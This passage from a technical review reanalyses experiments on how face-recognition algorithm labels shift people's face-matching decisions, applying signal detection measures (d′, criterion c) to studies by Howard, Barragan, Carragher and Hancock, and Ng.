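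The kind of attention may matter too. Esterman, Prinzmetal and colleagues (2007), in *Voluntary and Involuntary Attention Affect Face Discrimination Differently*, compared reliable cues with cues that predicted nothing. A part of the brain that responds to faces was more active with the reliable cues, which engage voluntary attention. Howard and colleagues cite the study for the general point that attention helps people discriminate faces. But labels that people have learned to trust might affect voluntary attention differently from unproven labels.

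The group without labels saw pages with a grey background and the words "compare faces". This is a sensible control, because every group had something to read and the difference was in the verdict. But if printed words of any kind distract people a little, all three groups were distracted, and comparing them with this group can't show that effect.

Mild inattention would fit the results quite well. Suppose the volunteers in the labelled groups copied the label on 7% of pairs and otherwise answered like the group without labels. With the label "same", their hit rate would be 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.70 = 0.72 and their false alarm rate 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.19 = 0.25. With the label "different", the rates would be 0.93 × 0.70 = 0.65 and 0.93 × 0.19 = 0.18. All four are within about 0.01 of the published rates. Shifting only the cut-off, by 0.11 in each direction, gives rates within about 0.02 of the published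 ones, but the sampling error is too large to show that either account fits better.

Copying the label on 7% of pairs would mean less than one pair per volunteer, and would lower d′ from 1.40 to about 1.3, well inside the intervals. So these data can't show whether volunteers always studied the faces but used a slightly different cut-off, or occasionally copied the label instead of studying the faces.

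A change in c also can't establish at what stage the label has its effect. Howard and colleagues write in their introduction that labels shift people's perception of similarity, but in their conclusion they write that the bias arises "at higher levels of decision making". Their results are compatible with both explanations. Hua, Hancock and Carragher took up the question in 2025.

### 0.39 of a point or a full step?

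The paper's abstract and results section give very different sizes for the effect. According to the abstract, labels shifted the volunteers' ratings "by a full step along the response scale". In the results section, the average rating was 0.39 points higher when a pair was labelled "same" than when it was labelled "different". The scale runs from −3 to 3 in whole numbers, so a full step would seem to be 1.

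The two figures are consistent because a rating equals −3 plus the number of cut-offs, out of six, that it exceeds. (A rating of 1 exceeds four of them, and −3 + 4 = 1.) The difference in average rating is therefore the sum of six differences, one for each cut-off, in the share of ratings above it. These add up to 0.39, so they average 0.065, which means that changing the label from "different" to "same" moved about 6.5 answers in every 100 across each cut-off, on average. The changes in the table are similar. At the cut-off between "not sure" and "somewhat certain this is the same person", H changed by 6 percentage points and F by 8.

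The labels moved the cut-off by a full step because that step was narrow. On the ROC plot, Howard and colleagues noticed that the two middle cut-offs, on either side of "not sure", lay so close together that the labels moved points by the whole distance between them. Volunteers gave a rating of 1 or more with the label "same" about as often as they gave a rating of 0 or more with the label "different". The distance between these two cut-offs is the share of "not sure" answers, so if the labels covered it by moving about 7 answers in 100, only about 7% of the answers can have been "not sure".

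The figure of 0.39 better describes how the ratings changed. For example, 39% of ratings could have gone up by one point while the rest stayed the same. The figure compares one label with its opposite, so if the ratings moved as symmetrically as c did, a single label changed the average by only about 0.2 points compared with no label.

The stronger wording has been repeated more widely than the number. On Privacy SOS, Lauren Chambers and Emiliano Falcon-Morano of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts wrote that labels "nudged people a whole number on the rating scale", and used the experiment to argue for a ban on government use of face recognition. Some undecided volunteers probably did go from 0 to 1, but the average rose by less than 1, so not every rating went up by a whole number.

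The narrow middle step also helps to explain why the volunteers without labels seemed to lean towards "different", with a c of 0.16. The analysis counted "not sure" as "different". Counting it as "same" would lower c by about 0.2, giving a very slight lean towards "same". The criterion shift between the labels would change little.

### Labels from a computer and from a person

Before the task, each volunteer answered a question about trust. In the computer group, 56% said they trusted a computer to identify a person and 8% said they did not. In the human group, 53% said they trusted a human to do it and 18% said they did not. The rest of both groups were not sure. In the group without labels, 73% said they trusted themselves to do it, the highest share of the three groups.

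The labels had almost identical effects whatever their supposed source:

| | Change in H | Change in F |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 0.058 | 0.087 |
| Human | 0.052 | 0.083 |

Each figure is the rate under "same" minus the rate under "different". The rows match more closely than the experiment's precision warrants. The published test statistics imply that the difference between the two sources has a standard error of about 0.04 for either rate. The true effect on F could therefore be up to 0.09 larger for one source than for the other, which is as large as the effect itself. The data do show that people followed labels credited to a person, so the effect isn't limited to computers.

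Chambers and Falcon-Morano write that labels affected even volunteers who had said they did not trust the source. The group averages don't show this. Even in the human group, fewer than one volunteer in five expressed distrust, so the others could have produced the whole effect. Testing the claim would require calculating the criterion shift separately for those who expressed distrust, and there were only about 20 of them in the human group and 8 in the computer group.

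### What 12 pairs can support

The six match pairs were split between two labels, so each volunteer judged only about three match pairs under each. The hit rate for one label could only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1, and the same was true of the false alarm rate. Most volunteers would have had at least one rate of 0 or 1, and with three pairs any correction would have largely determined the result. Howard and colleagues therefore averaged the rates across all volunteers and calculated d′ and c for the group.

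Even the plain percentages are a poor measure of individuals' ability. Without labels, the volunteers' scores ranged from 50% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. If everyone had the same ability and a 75% chance of getting each pair right, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 12.5 points on a test of 12 pairs. We also can't tell from the experiment who followed the labels and who ignored them. A group shift of 0.22 might mean everybody moved a little or a few people moved a lot.

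The small number of pairs also limits how far the results apply to other faces. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial that uses ratings of faces as its example, warns against treating only the participants as a random sample, but the intervals for d′ and c seem to have been calculated that way. For the 720 answers that the group without labels gave to each kind of pair, the simple formula for the variance of d′ gives an interval of ±0.14. The published interval is about ±0.155, so it can include almost none of the uncertainty from the choice of these 12 pairs.

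Part of that uncertainty cancels out because all three groups judged the same pairs. The rest depends on whether labels affect some pairs more than others. They may, since the ratings of six pairs differed significantly between the two labels and those of the other six did not. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that when everyone sees a small set of stimuli in the same order, the effects of a stimulus can't be separated from the effects of its position. Howard and colleagues' volunteers all saw the pairs in the same order.

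One of the paper's tests does allow for differences between pairs. It uses the average shift in rating for each pair, and these 12 averages differ from zero as a group (p = 0.007). The test statistic implies a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.65 points around the overall average of 0.39. This is reasonable evidence that labels would shift ratings for other faces of this kind, though by an uncertain amount. The paper has no corresponding test for d′, and its evidence that labels do not change sensitivity comes from six match pairs and six mismatch pairs.

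## Barragan and colleagues, 2022: masked faces and stated accuracy

Howard and colleagues' volunteers shifted their criterion by only 0.22, on pairs that people got right three times in four without help. Under the contingent-criterion model, a label should influence viewers more when the faces are harder to tell apart. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) made the faces harder to compare by covering part of one photograph with a mask. In a second study, they also told people how accurate the algorithm was.

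### Why harder faces call for a larger shift

The best criterion shift is 2 × ln[p/(1 − p)]/d′, where p is the label's accuracy (or what the viewer believes it to be). The shift grows as d′ falls, because the same felt similarity is weaker evidence when faces are harder to match. With a d′ of 1.6, a pair whose felt similarity is one unit above the midpoint is five times as likely to be a match as a mismatch. With a d′ of 0.8, it is only 2.2 times as likely. So when faces are harder to match, a pair must lie further from the midpoint before the viewer should overrule the label.

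| Believed accuracy | Best shift, d′ = 1.6 | Best shift, d′ = 0.8 | Wrong labels overruled, d′ = 1.6 | Wrong labels overruled, d′ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.77 | 1.55 | 66% | 35% |
| 95% | 3.68 | 7.36 | 15% | 0.05% |

Halving d′ doubles the best shift in criterion. A viewer with a d′ of 0.8 who believes the algorithm is 95% accurate should copy almost every label. So if people follow labels more on masked faces, they don't necessarily trust the labels more. They may even trust them less, because a mask also hides part of the face from the algorithm. A viewer who allows for this should shift less than the table shows.

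People adjust to difficulty imperfectly in other tasks. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, Fazioli, Hadad and colleagues (2025) had 83 adults, 34 of them autistic, sort tilted patches into two categories at seven levels of contrast. In two of the three blocks, one category was three times as common as the other, which in the formula is equivalent to a label that is right 75% of the time. Neither group put its criterion where the formula requires. *Leaving money on the table* attributes the under-use of aids partly to people's failure to increase their reliance on them enough when a task gets harder.

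### Study 1: the same faces with and without masks

Barragan and colleagues recruited people around Washington, DC, who were taking part in other biometric tests, and gave them a tablet version of Howard and colleagues' task. The task again had 12 test pairs, two celebrity pairs as a check, and a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers chose the match pairs and the mismatch pairs that a commercial algorithm scored as most similar. The labels were again random, with each pair labelled "same" in one version and "different" in the other.

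The analysis included 150 people. Of these, 49 saw unmasked faces without labels, 51 saw unmasked faces with labels, and 50 saw labelled pairs in which a grey digital mask covered the lower part of the right-hand face. Counting ratings of 1 or more as "same" gives these results:

| Faces | Label | H | F | Correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | None | 0.69 | 0.14 | 77% | 1.56 | 0.29 |
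| Unmasked | "different" | 0.75 | 0.16 | 79% | 1.66 | 0.15 |
| Unmasked | "same" | 0.82 | 0.21 | 81% | 1.74 | −0.06 |
| Masked | "different" | 0.52 | 0.13 | 70% | 1.19 | 0.55 |
| Masked | "same" | 0.59 | 0.33 | 63% | 0.67 | 0.10 |

The criterion shift was 0.21 on unmasked faces, almost exactly what Howard and colleagues had found, and 0.45 on masked faces. Most of the difference came from the mismatch pairs. Changing the label from "different" to "same" raised the hit rate by 7 percentage points on both masked and unmasked pairs, but it raised the false alarm rate by 20 points on masked pairs and 5 points on unmasked pairs.

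The criterion shift grew from 0.21 without masks to 0.45 with them, slightly more than the 0.38 the model predicts if people trusted the labels equally in both conditions. Averaged over the two labels, d′ was 1.70 without masks and 0.93 with them, so the model predicts that the shift grows by a factor of 1.70/0.93.

However, the data are also compatible with masks not increasing the criterion shift. If the estimates are treated as independent, the published intervals for c imply a 95% interval of about −0.11 to 0.59 for the increase. Using a bootstrap analysis, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate uncertainty, Barragan and colleagues found that masks significantly increased the label's effect on false alarms. They reported no such result for the criterion shift. The shift for unmasked faces was not significantly different from zero.

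The model also requires an unaided d′ for masked faces, but nobody in the study judged masked faces without labels. Masks alone make the task harder. Carragher and Hancock (2020), in *Surgical face masks impair human face matching performance*, found a large impairment, which was the same size whether one or both faces wore a superimposed mask. *Face masks and fake masks* also found lower accuracy with photographs of people wearing real coverings. Without a baseline, one can't tell whether the labels reduced d′ further.

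The gap of 0.52 between the d′ values for masked faces (1.19 and 0.67) is a warning sign, because a label that only moves the criterion should leave d′ the same. With an ROC slope of 0.8, a criterion shift of 0.45 would produce a gap of only 0.10. The interval for the observed gap runs from about 0.05 to 1.0, so chance could explain much of the rest. The second study, which had more than three times as many people per condition, supports this explanation because it found gaps of 0.19 and −0.03.

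### A larger criterion shift or a larger change in ratings?

According to the abstract, masks "more than doubled" the labels' influence on people's ratings. In the results section, the quantity that more than doubled is the criterion shift. The two are related but can change independently, because c depends only on the cut-off between "not sure" and "somewhat certain this is the same person", while the average rating depends on all six cut-offs.

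Suppose a "same" label moves 10 answers in 100 from 0 to 1. The average rating rises by 0.1, and the share of "same" answers rises by 10 percentage points. If the label instead moves 10 answers in 100 from 1 to 3, the average rises by 0.2, but c doesn't change, because those answers would have been "same" anyway and the label only made people more confident in them.

Labels changed the ratings more when the faces were masked. Changing the label significantly changed the average rating of 4 of the 12 masked pairs but only 1 of the 12 unmasked pairs, and across all 12 pairs the changes were significantly larger with masks (p < 0.05). This is better evidence than the values of c that masks increased the labels' effect, but some of the difference could come from how people used the rating scale.

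One clue is that ratings averaged 1.88 points from zero in both conditions, although people were much less accurate with masks. When d′ falls, the curves move closer together, and fewer pairs look very alike or very different. If people still give equally extreme ratings, they must have set their cut-offs closer together, so a label that shifts every cut-off by a given distance will change the ratings of more pairs.

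A calculation suggests that this effect is fairly small. For a viewer with a d′ of 1.6 and six cut-offs spaced 0.6 apart around the midpoint, a label change that moves every cut-off by 0.2 changes the average rating by 0.28. With a d′ of 0.8, the cut-offs have to be about 0.49 apart to keep the ratings equally extreme, and the same 0.2 shift changes the average by 0.34. Masks could therefore increase the change in ratings by about a fifth without a larger criterion shift, but they could hardly double it this way.

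The same ambiguity affects the paper's ROC plots. For each cut-off, Barragan and colleagues drew a band showing the range of c between the two labels. Where neighbouring bands overlap, a change of label moves the criterion by about a full step on the scale. The bands barely touched for unmasked faces but overlapped extensively for masked faces, even at fairly confident ratings. Bands would also overlap if the cut-offs were closer together, but the values of c suggest that they overlapped mainly because the cut-offs moved further.

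*Under my umbrella* mentions ordinal models as an alternative way to analyse rating scales. Such a model estimates all the cut-offs at once, so it can show whether a label moves them together or only makes the ratings at one end more extreme.

### Study 2: "correct 65% of the time" or "95% of the time"

The second study included 497 people. Two groups judged masked faces with labels. Barragan and colleagues told 162 people that the algorithm was correct 65% of the time and 172 that it was correct 95% of the time. The labels were actually right half the time in both groups. The stated figure remained on the screen beside each pair, and participants had to pick it in a multiple-choice question to stay in the analysis. The other 163 people saw unmasked faces without labels.

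| Faces and stated accuracy | Label | H | F | Correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked, no algorithm | None | 0.72 | 0.17 | 78% | 1.54 | 0.18 |
| Masked, 65% | "different" | 0.59 | 0.24 | 68% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Masked, 65% | "same" | 0.66 | 0.29 | 69% | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Masked, 95% | "different" | 0.61 | 0.21 | 70% | 1.09 | 0.27 |
| Masked, 95% | "same" | 0.67 | 0.32 | 67% | 0.90 | 0.02 |

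As predicted, the criterion shift was larger in the 95% group (0.25) than in the 65% group (0.16), but the difference of 0.09 has an interval of about −0.10 to 0.28. The label significantly changed the average rating of 5 of the 12 pairs in the 95% group and none in the 65% group, but the overall difference between the groups just missed significance (p = 0.06).

Both shifts were far smaller than the stated accuracy warranted. The last column below gives the accuracy at which each observed shift would have been optimal.

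| Faces and stated accuracy | Average d′ | Best shift | Observed shift | Accuracy that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked, none stated | 1.70 | – | 0.21 | 54% |
| Masked, none stated | 0.93 | – | 0.45 | 55% |
| Masked, 65% | 0.96 | 1.3 | 0.16 | 52% |
| Masked, 95% | 1.00 | 5.9 | 0.25 | 53% |

The optimal criterion shift is more than four times as large for the 95% group as for the 65% group, but the observed shift was only about 1.6 times as large. People told that the algorithm was right 95% of the time still disagreed with 46% of its labels. They would have given much the same answers if they had copied one label in twelve and judged the other pairs without using the labels.

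As in Howard and colleagues' experiment, the labels were random, so any shift in response to them was unwarranted. But given the accuracy stated on their screens, the participants used the labels far too little.

Barragan and colleagues conclude instead that making people aware of an algorithm's errors reduces its influence. They compare the shifts of 0.16 and 0.25 with the shift of 0.45 in Study 1, which didn't mention accuracy. They suggest that people assume by default that algorithms are highly accurate and defer to them when the task gets difficult. This is possible, but the comparison is between two separate studies, because Study 2 had no group that saw masks and labels without an accuracy figure. The two control groups performed almost identically, which makes the comparison more reasonable. Even so, only the 65% group's shift was significantly smaller than the shift in Study 1. The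 95% group's shift was smaller by 0.20, with an interval from about −0.07 to 0.47.

Following labels less helps only when the labels are poor. Suppose people with a d′ of 0.9 and no bias of their own worked with an algorithm that was 95% accurate. They would get 74% of pairs right with a criterion shift of 0.45, but only 70% with a shift of 0.16. Barragan and colleagues recommend training that gives people a realistic idea of how well algorithms perform compared with humans, which should make people follow an accurate algorithm more.

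### Trust before and after

In Study 1, people trusted the algorithm beforehand about as much as those without labels trusted themselves. Study 2 asked about trust both before and after the task:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 77% | 68% |
| Told 65% | 69% | 45% |
| Told 95% | 69% | 53% |

Participants had not been told whether their answers were right. Barragan and colleagues suggest that people compared the labels with their own impressions and lost trust when the two disagreed. They had reason to lose trust, because only about 54% of the answers in the 95% group matched the label. If the algorithm had really been 95% accurate, about 67% would have matched even if people had ignored it.

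Trust fell by 24 percentage points in the 65% group and by 16 in the 95% group. On this account, the 95% group should have lost more, because an algorithm that really was 65% accurate would have matched only about 56% of answers, close to the 53% that did match in the 65% group. The difference in trust between the two groups after the task is small enough to be due to chance. Trust also fell by 9 points among people who saw no labels, so some of the loss probably came from finding out how hard the task was.

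When asked afterwards how accurate the algorithm had been, participants mostly gave answers in line with the figure they had been told, so many people in the 95% group seem to have believed it. Yet only about half of that group said they would trust the algorithm to identify a person, and their face-matching decisions followed its labels only slightly.

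## Carragher and Hancock, 2023: help from an accurate algorithm

Carragher and Hancock showed people accurate labels, unlike the random labels that Barragan and colleagues described to some people as right 95% of the time. They also measured how well the same people did without labels. Their paper, accepted in 2022 and printed in 2023, contains five experiments with 608 online participants living in the UK. For each experiment, they preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data.

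In all five experiments, participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84. Half the pairs in each set were match pairs. The pairs came from the Expertise in Facial Comparison Test, whose photographs show people in everyday settings on different days. During the second set, a line below the question showed the computer's answer, "same" or "different". For the control groups, this line stated that the computer was offline. Except in Experiment 2b, Carragher and Hancock told participants exactly how accurate the system was. They also asked participants to correct the system whenever they thought it was wrong.

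The labels came from a real algorithm that had classified all 168 pairs correctly, so Carragher and Hancock created mistakes by reversing its labels on the pairs whose similarity scores were closest to its threshold. They always reversed the labels of equal numbers of match and mismatch pairs. In a set of 84 pairs, reversing one of each gives 97.6% accuracy, three of each gives 92.9%, and 19 of each gives 54.8%.

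### Better than alone, worse than the system

| Experiment | System's accuracy | Correct, unaided | Correct, aided | d′, unaided | d′, aided | System's own d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% | 1.67 | 2.34 | 3.96 |
| 1b (similarity score shown) | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% | 1.63 | 2.52 | 3.96 |
| 2a | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% | 1.70 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| 2a | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% | 1.51 | 1.43 | 0.24 |
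| 2b (accuracy not stated) | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% | 1.55 | 2.08 | 2.93 |
| 2b (accuracy not stated) | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% | 1.57 | 1.48 | 0.24 |
| 3 (errors on easy pairs) | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 1.58 | 2.27 | 2.62 |
| 3 (errors on hard pairs) | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% | 1.67 | 2.13 | 2.62 |

Every accurate system raised d′ significantly. The 54.8% accurate system made no significant difference, and d′ changed by no more than 0.10 in any control group.

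However, people with an accurate system always did significantly worse than the system would have done alone. In Experiment 1a, they made about 14 mistakes in 84 pairs, while the system made two. At least 12 of their mistakes therefore came from overruling a correct label, even though they knew the system was 97.6% accurate. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that labels helped most when people had the least time, but that people still didn't reach the system's accuracy.

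In Experiment 1b, participants also saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, with the threshold at 0.50. The two mislabelled pairs had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold than the scores of any other pair. A viewer could have accepted nearly every label and saved their attention for the few pairs with scores near 0.50. d′ rose by 0.89, compared with 0.67 in Experiment 1a. Carragher and Hancock had expected the scores to reduce the benefit of the labels, because people might overrule the system more often on borderline pairs. The difference between the two increases was not significant, and its interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.50, so the scores may have helped quite a lot or not at all.

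### Why the overall criterion stayed the same

Participants leaned towards "different" at the start of each experiment, but less so in the second half. In Experiment 1a, c fell from 0.36 to 0.20, and in the other experiments it fell by between 0.13 and 0.18. These figures are averages over all groups, but c did not change significantly more with labels than without them in any experiment. Carragher and Hancock attribute the change to the length of the test, since people tend to drift towards "same" in long face-matching tasks.

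Taken alone, these values of c would suggest that the labels had no effect on anyone's readiness to answer "same". But the results for individual pairs in Experiment 1a show that people did follow the labels. Carragher and Hancock report how much accuracy changed between the two halves for rightly and wrongly labelled pairs. Subtracting the change in the control group and sorting by label gives the following changes in the share of "same" answers, in percentage points:

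| Label | Match pairs | Mismatch pairs |
|---|---|---|
| "same" | +11.7 | +12.2 |
| "different" | −10.2 | −6.0 |

"Same" answers became more common under the label "same" and less common under the label "different", for both kinds of pair. (The figures for wrong labels are rough, because each comes from only two pairs.)

The criterion shift between the two labels didn't affect the overall c because nearly all match pairs carried the label "same" and nearly all mismatch pairs carried the label "different". The hit rate therefore rose and the false alarm rate fell. These two changes roughly cancel in c but add up in d′, so the shift appeared as a gain in d′.

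d′ could have risen without people seeing the faces any better. If the labels had only made people examine the faces more carefully, accuracy should have risen on wrongly labelled pairs too, but it fell by 10 to 12 points relative to the controls. The criterion shift could still mask a small improvement in perception.

### How far did people move their cut-off?

The contingent-criterion model, in which a label only moves the cut-off, by a distance δ, can estimate how closely people followed the labels. In Experiment 2a, the group with the 92.9% accurate system had an unaided d′ of 1.70, so the curves peak at +0.85 and −0.85. Suppose that δ is 0.36. People then answer "same" to Φ(0.85 + 0.36), or 88.7%, of the match pairs labelled "same" and to Φ(0.85 − 0.36), or 68.8%, of those labelled "different". The system labelled 39 of the 42 match pairs correctly, so

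H = (39/42) × 0.887 + (3/42) × 0.688 = 0.873

If the cut-off without labels is at 0, F is 1 − 0.873, or 0.127, the pooled c is 0, and the pooled d′ is 2.28, the value Carragher and Hancock found. A modest criterion shift is enough to explain the entire gain.

The same calculation for the other groups with an accurate system, leaving out Experiment 3, gives these values:

| Experiment | δ that reproduces the gain | Best δ | d′ with the best δ | System's own d′ |
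|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.36 | 2.22 | 3.99 | 3.96 |
| 1b | 0.48 | 2.28 | 3.99 | 3.96 |
| 2a | 0.36 | 1.51 | 3.08 | 2.93 |
| 2b | 0.33 | 1.65 | 3.03 | 2.93 |

In Experiment 2a, people moved their cut-off only about a quarter as far as they should have. They would have needed a δ of about 0.96 just to match the system's performance. People should have had a larger δ in Experiment 1a, where the system was more accurate, but the estimate is 0.36 in both experiments. Telling people the system's accuracy seems to have made little difference, since the estimate for Experiment 2b is nearly as large.

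In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed all five experiments with a hierarchical signal detection model. They compared people's performance with that of several strategies for combining a person's judgement with an aid's, ranging from very efficient to very inefficient. People's performance was closest to that of the least efficient strategies, which agrees with the small values of δ.

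Carragher and Hancock conclude that human ability limits what a person and an algorithm can achieve together. Under the model, limited ability seems to explain only part of the result. The participants had little to add to the system. Even with the best δ, they would have got 93.8% of pairs right in Experiment 2a, which is less than one extra pair in 84 compared with the system alone, so it is unsurprising that they failed to beat it. But ability doesn't explain why they got only 84.0% right, because anyone can reach 92.9% by copying every label.

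### The system that was barely better than chance

Carragher and Hancock expected the 54.8% accurate system to make people worse at matching faces. When it didn't, they suggested that participants in Experiment 2a had given its labels little weight because they knew how inaccurate it was. In Experiment 2b, participants knew only that the system would be right on "most" trials, and d′ again stayed about the same. Carragher and Hancock took this as a sign that people can gauge a system's accuracy while using it.

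This is possible, but following the labels would have barely reduced performance. Suppose this group, whose unaided d′ was 1.51, had followed the poor system's labels as much as the other group followed the accurate ones (δ = 0.36). A little over half of the labels would have pushed them towards the right answer, and the rest towards the wrong one. Their hit rate would have fallen from 77.5% to 77.1%, and their d′ from 1.51 to 1.48.

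An experiment of this size could not have detected a drop of 0.03 in d′. In Experiment 2a, d′ fell by 0.08 both in this group and in the control group, so the estimated effect of the labels is zero, with a margin of about 0.21 either way based on the published intervals. Even a δ of 0.7, twice the estimate for the accurate system, would lower d′ by only 0.20, which is within that margin. The lack of a difference between the groups is therefore to be expected whether people discounted the labels or followed them as readily as a good system's labels.

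Sorting the answers by label could settle this. In each half of the test, the 54.8% accurate system labelled 23 match pairs and 19 mismatch pairs "same", and 19 match pairs and 23 mismatch pairs "different". These are enough pairs to estimate d′ and c for each label. A δ of 0.36 would produce a criterion shift of 0.72, which would be easy to detect with 46 participants. The control group judged the same pairs without labels, so its answers could serve as the baseline.

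### Where the assumptions fail

The calculations start from a c of 0, which means no bias without labels, but people without labels leaned towards "different". Starting from a c of 0.2 makes very little difference. A δ of 0.36 still gives an aided d′ of 2.28 in Experiment 2a, and the pooled c changes by less than 0.01.

They also assume that, without labels, d′ would have stayed the same in the second half. In the control group of Experiment 2a, d′ fell slightly. If it would have fallen by the same amount in the group with the accurate system, the δ needed to explain that group's result rises from 0.36 to about 0.41.

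The assumption that people and the algorithm make independent errors is more of a problem, because people also tended to find the wrongly labelled pairs difficult. The algorithm's similarity score correlated with human accuracy at 0.56 for match pairs and −0.27 for mismatch pairs, so people did somewhat worse on mismatch pairs with higher similarity scores.

With an accurate system, this hardly affects the estimate of δ, because only a few pairs have wrong labels. But it lowers the best possible result, because people are less able to spot wrong labels on pairs that also mislead them. So the d′ of 3.08 for Experiment 2a is probably too high.

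It has a larger effect with the 54.8% accurate system, which mislabels nearly half of the pairs. Suppose that people working alone correctly judge 85% of the match pairs it labels correctly and 67% of those it labels wrongly, and 81% and 73% of the corresponding mismatch pairs. More of the wrongly labelled pairs then lie close to the cut-off, where a small shift changes many answers. A δ of 0.36 would lower d′ by a little over 0.1 instead of 0.03. This drop is still within the margin of error, but it makes the unchanged d′ slightly better evidence that people discounted the labels.

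### Easy errors and hard errors

In Experiment 3, Carragher and Hancock varied whether the system made its errors on pairs that people also find difficult. They used two systems, each of which mislabelled eight of the 84 pairs in the aided half. One mislabelled the pairs that people find easiest, which participants working alone had got right about 96% of the time. The other mislabelled the hardest pairs, which participants working alone had got right about 45% of the time.

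Carragher and Hancock expected people to notice the easy errors and so do better than the system. Someone who accepted every correct label and judged the eight mislabelled pairs as well as people do alone would have got over 99% right with the easy errors and about 95% with the hard ones. The two groups actually got 82.9% and 83.1% respectively. They improved by 7.6 and 6.6 percentage points, and the gains in d′ (0.69 and 0.46) did not differ significantly either.

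A small criterion shift would also predict similar results for the two groups. If a shift of 0.36 is applied to the average unaided accuracy on these pairs, a wrong label lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points on an easy pair and 13 on a hard one, while a correct label raises it by about 2 and 14. But only eight pairs of each kind are affected, so the group with easy errors should gain just 2 points more over the whole test. The actual difference was about 1 point, with a margin of error larger than either figure. Accepting obvious errors was not the main reason people lost their advantage. They made about 14 mistakes and only eight labels were wrong, so at least six or so mistakes came from overruling correct labels.

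Accuracy fell when the system mislabelled an easy pair, which Carragher and Hancock find worrying because human supervisors are there to catch such errors. It fell further on hard pairs, and they suggest this is because people relied more on the system when they were less sure of their own answer. But a cut-off that moved equally far for every pair would also produce this pattern, because few easy pairs lie near the cut-off.

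The pattern rules out random copying as the main strategy. If people had copied the label on a random 10% of pairs and ignored it on the rest, wrong labels would have lowered their accuracy by about 9.6 percentage points on the easy pairs but only 4.5 on the hard ones, where they would often have been wrong anyway. Carragher and Hancock found a larger drop on the hard pairs. People may still have copied the label only when in doubt.

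### People who trusted the system more

An average δ can hide large differences between people. With accurate labels, the standard deviation of people's d′ values rose from 0.54 to 0.74 on average across the groups, compared with a rise from 0.55 to 0.61 in the control groups. The larger rise would be expected if some people followed the labels much more than others. In Experiment 1a, Carragher and Hancock found no significant correlation between people's unaided d′ and how much they gained from the labels, so differences in ability don't seem to explain the wider spread.

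*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) examined trust instead, looking first at the 101 people who had seen labels in Experiments 1a and 1b. Those who said they would prefer a computer's help to a person's had improved by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for those who preferred a person's. They were asked at the end, so a good experience with the system could have caused the preference.

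A new experiment therefore measured trust in 160 people in the United States before they saw the labels. They judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with a system they knew was 95% accurate. Their accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%, again below the system's. The median improvement was 10 percentage points among the 130 people who said they trusted the system and 6.25 among the 30 who didn't. People who trusted the system more than they trusted themselves also achieved a larger share of their possible improvement, with a correlation of 0.32.

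The study reports accuracy instead of d′ and c because accuracy and d′ were almost perfectly correlated. In the model, the average result corresponds to a δ of about 0.5, while the best value is about 1.6. If most people follow an accurate system too little, those who trust it more will follow it more closely and do better, though the same trust would make them do worse with a poor system.

Even with this accurate system, people who trusted it did worse on the two pairs it mislabelled. On average, they judged 1.55 of these pairs correctly without labels and 1.06 with the wrong labels. They lost about half a pair but gained far more on the 38 pairs with correct labels.

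Participants underestimated their own ability, so overconfidence doesn't explain why they overruled the system. After working alone, they guessed on average that they had got 64% right, when the true figure was 82%. Someone who believes that they are right 64% of the time and the system 95% of the time should copy nearly every label. But most participants expected to do worse than the system even with its help, and the average prediction was 81.5% correct. This may be partly because they were told to give their own answer and might have felt that copying wasn't really doing the task.

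### An unreliable aid that seemed to move c

In the experiments described so far, labels with balanced errors did not change the overall criterion. Ng (2024) reports an exception in *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow. One hundred people judged 40 pairs from the Kent Face Matching Test. A third saw no labels, a third saw labels that were always right, and a third saw labels that were wrong on six match pairs and six mismatch pairs. All had first taken the Glasgow Face Matching Test without labels.

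| Labels | c on the first test | c on the main test | d′ on the main test | Match pairs correct | Mismatch pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.86 | 66.7% | 64.4% |
| Always right | −0.03 | −0.18 | 0.84 | 70.8% | 58.9% |
| 70% right | −0.07 | −0.26 | 0.83 | 74.3% | 56.0% |

On the main test, d′ was almost identical in the three groups, but c was 0.25 lower with the unreliable labels than with no labels (p = 0.04). Ng concludes that unreliable advice makes people more likely to answer "match", even when the faces belong to different people.

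In the group whose labels were always right, accuracy on mismatch pairs was 5.5 percentage points lower than in the group without labels. Every mismatch pair in the first group was labelled "different", so following the labels, even weakly, should have improved accuracy on those pairs. A lower overall c in this group therefore can't be explained by people following "same" more readily than "different", although that could lower c even when the labels are balanced. For example, a cut-off that moved by 0.5 after "same" and did not move after "different" would lower overall c by about 0.25.

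When the labels are always right, the gain in d′ is exactly 2δ. Ng's experiment found no gain, and the spread of individual scores puts the upper limit for δ at about 0.13. These participants seem to have paid very little attention to the labels, perhaps because Ng told them only that the labels might not be accurate. People who barely follow the labels can't shift their overall criterion by following one label more than the other.

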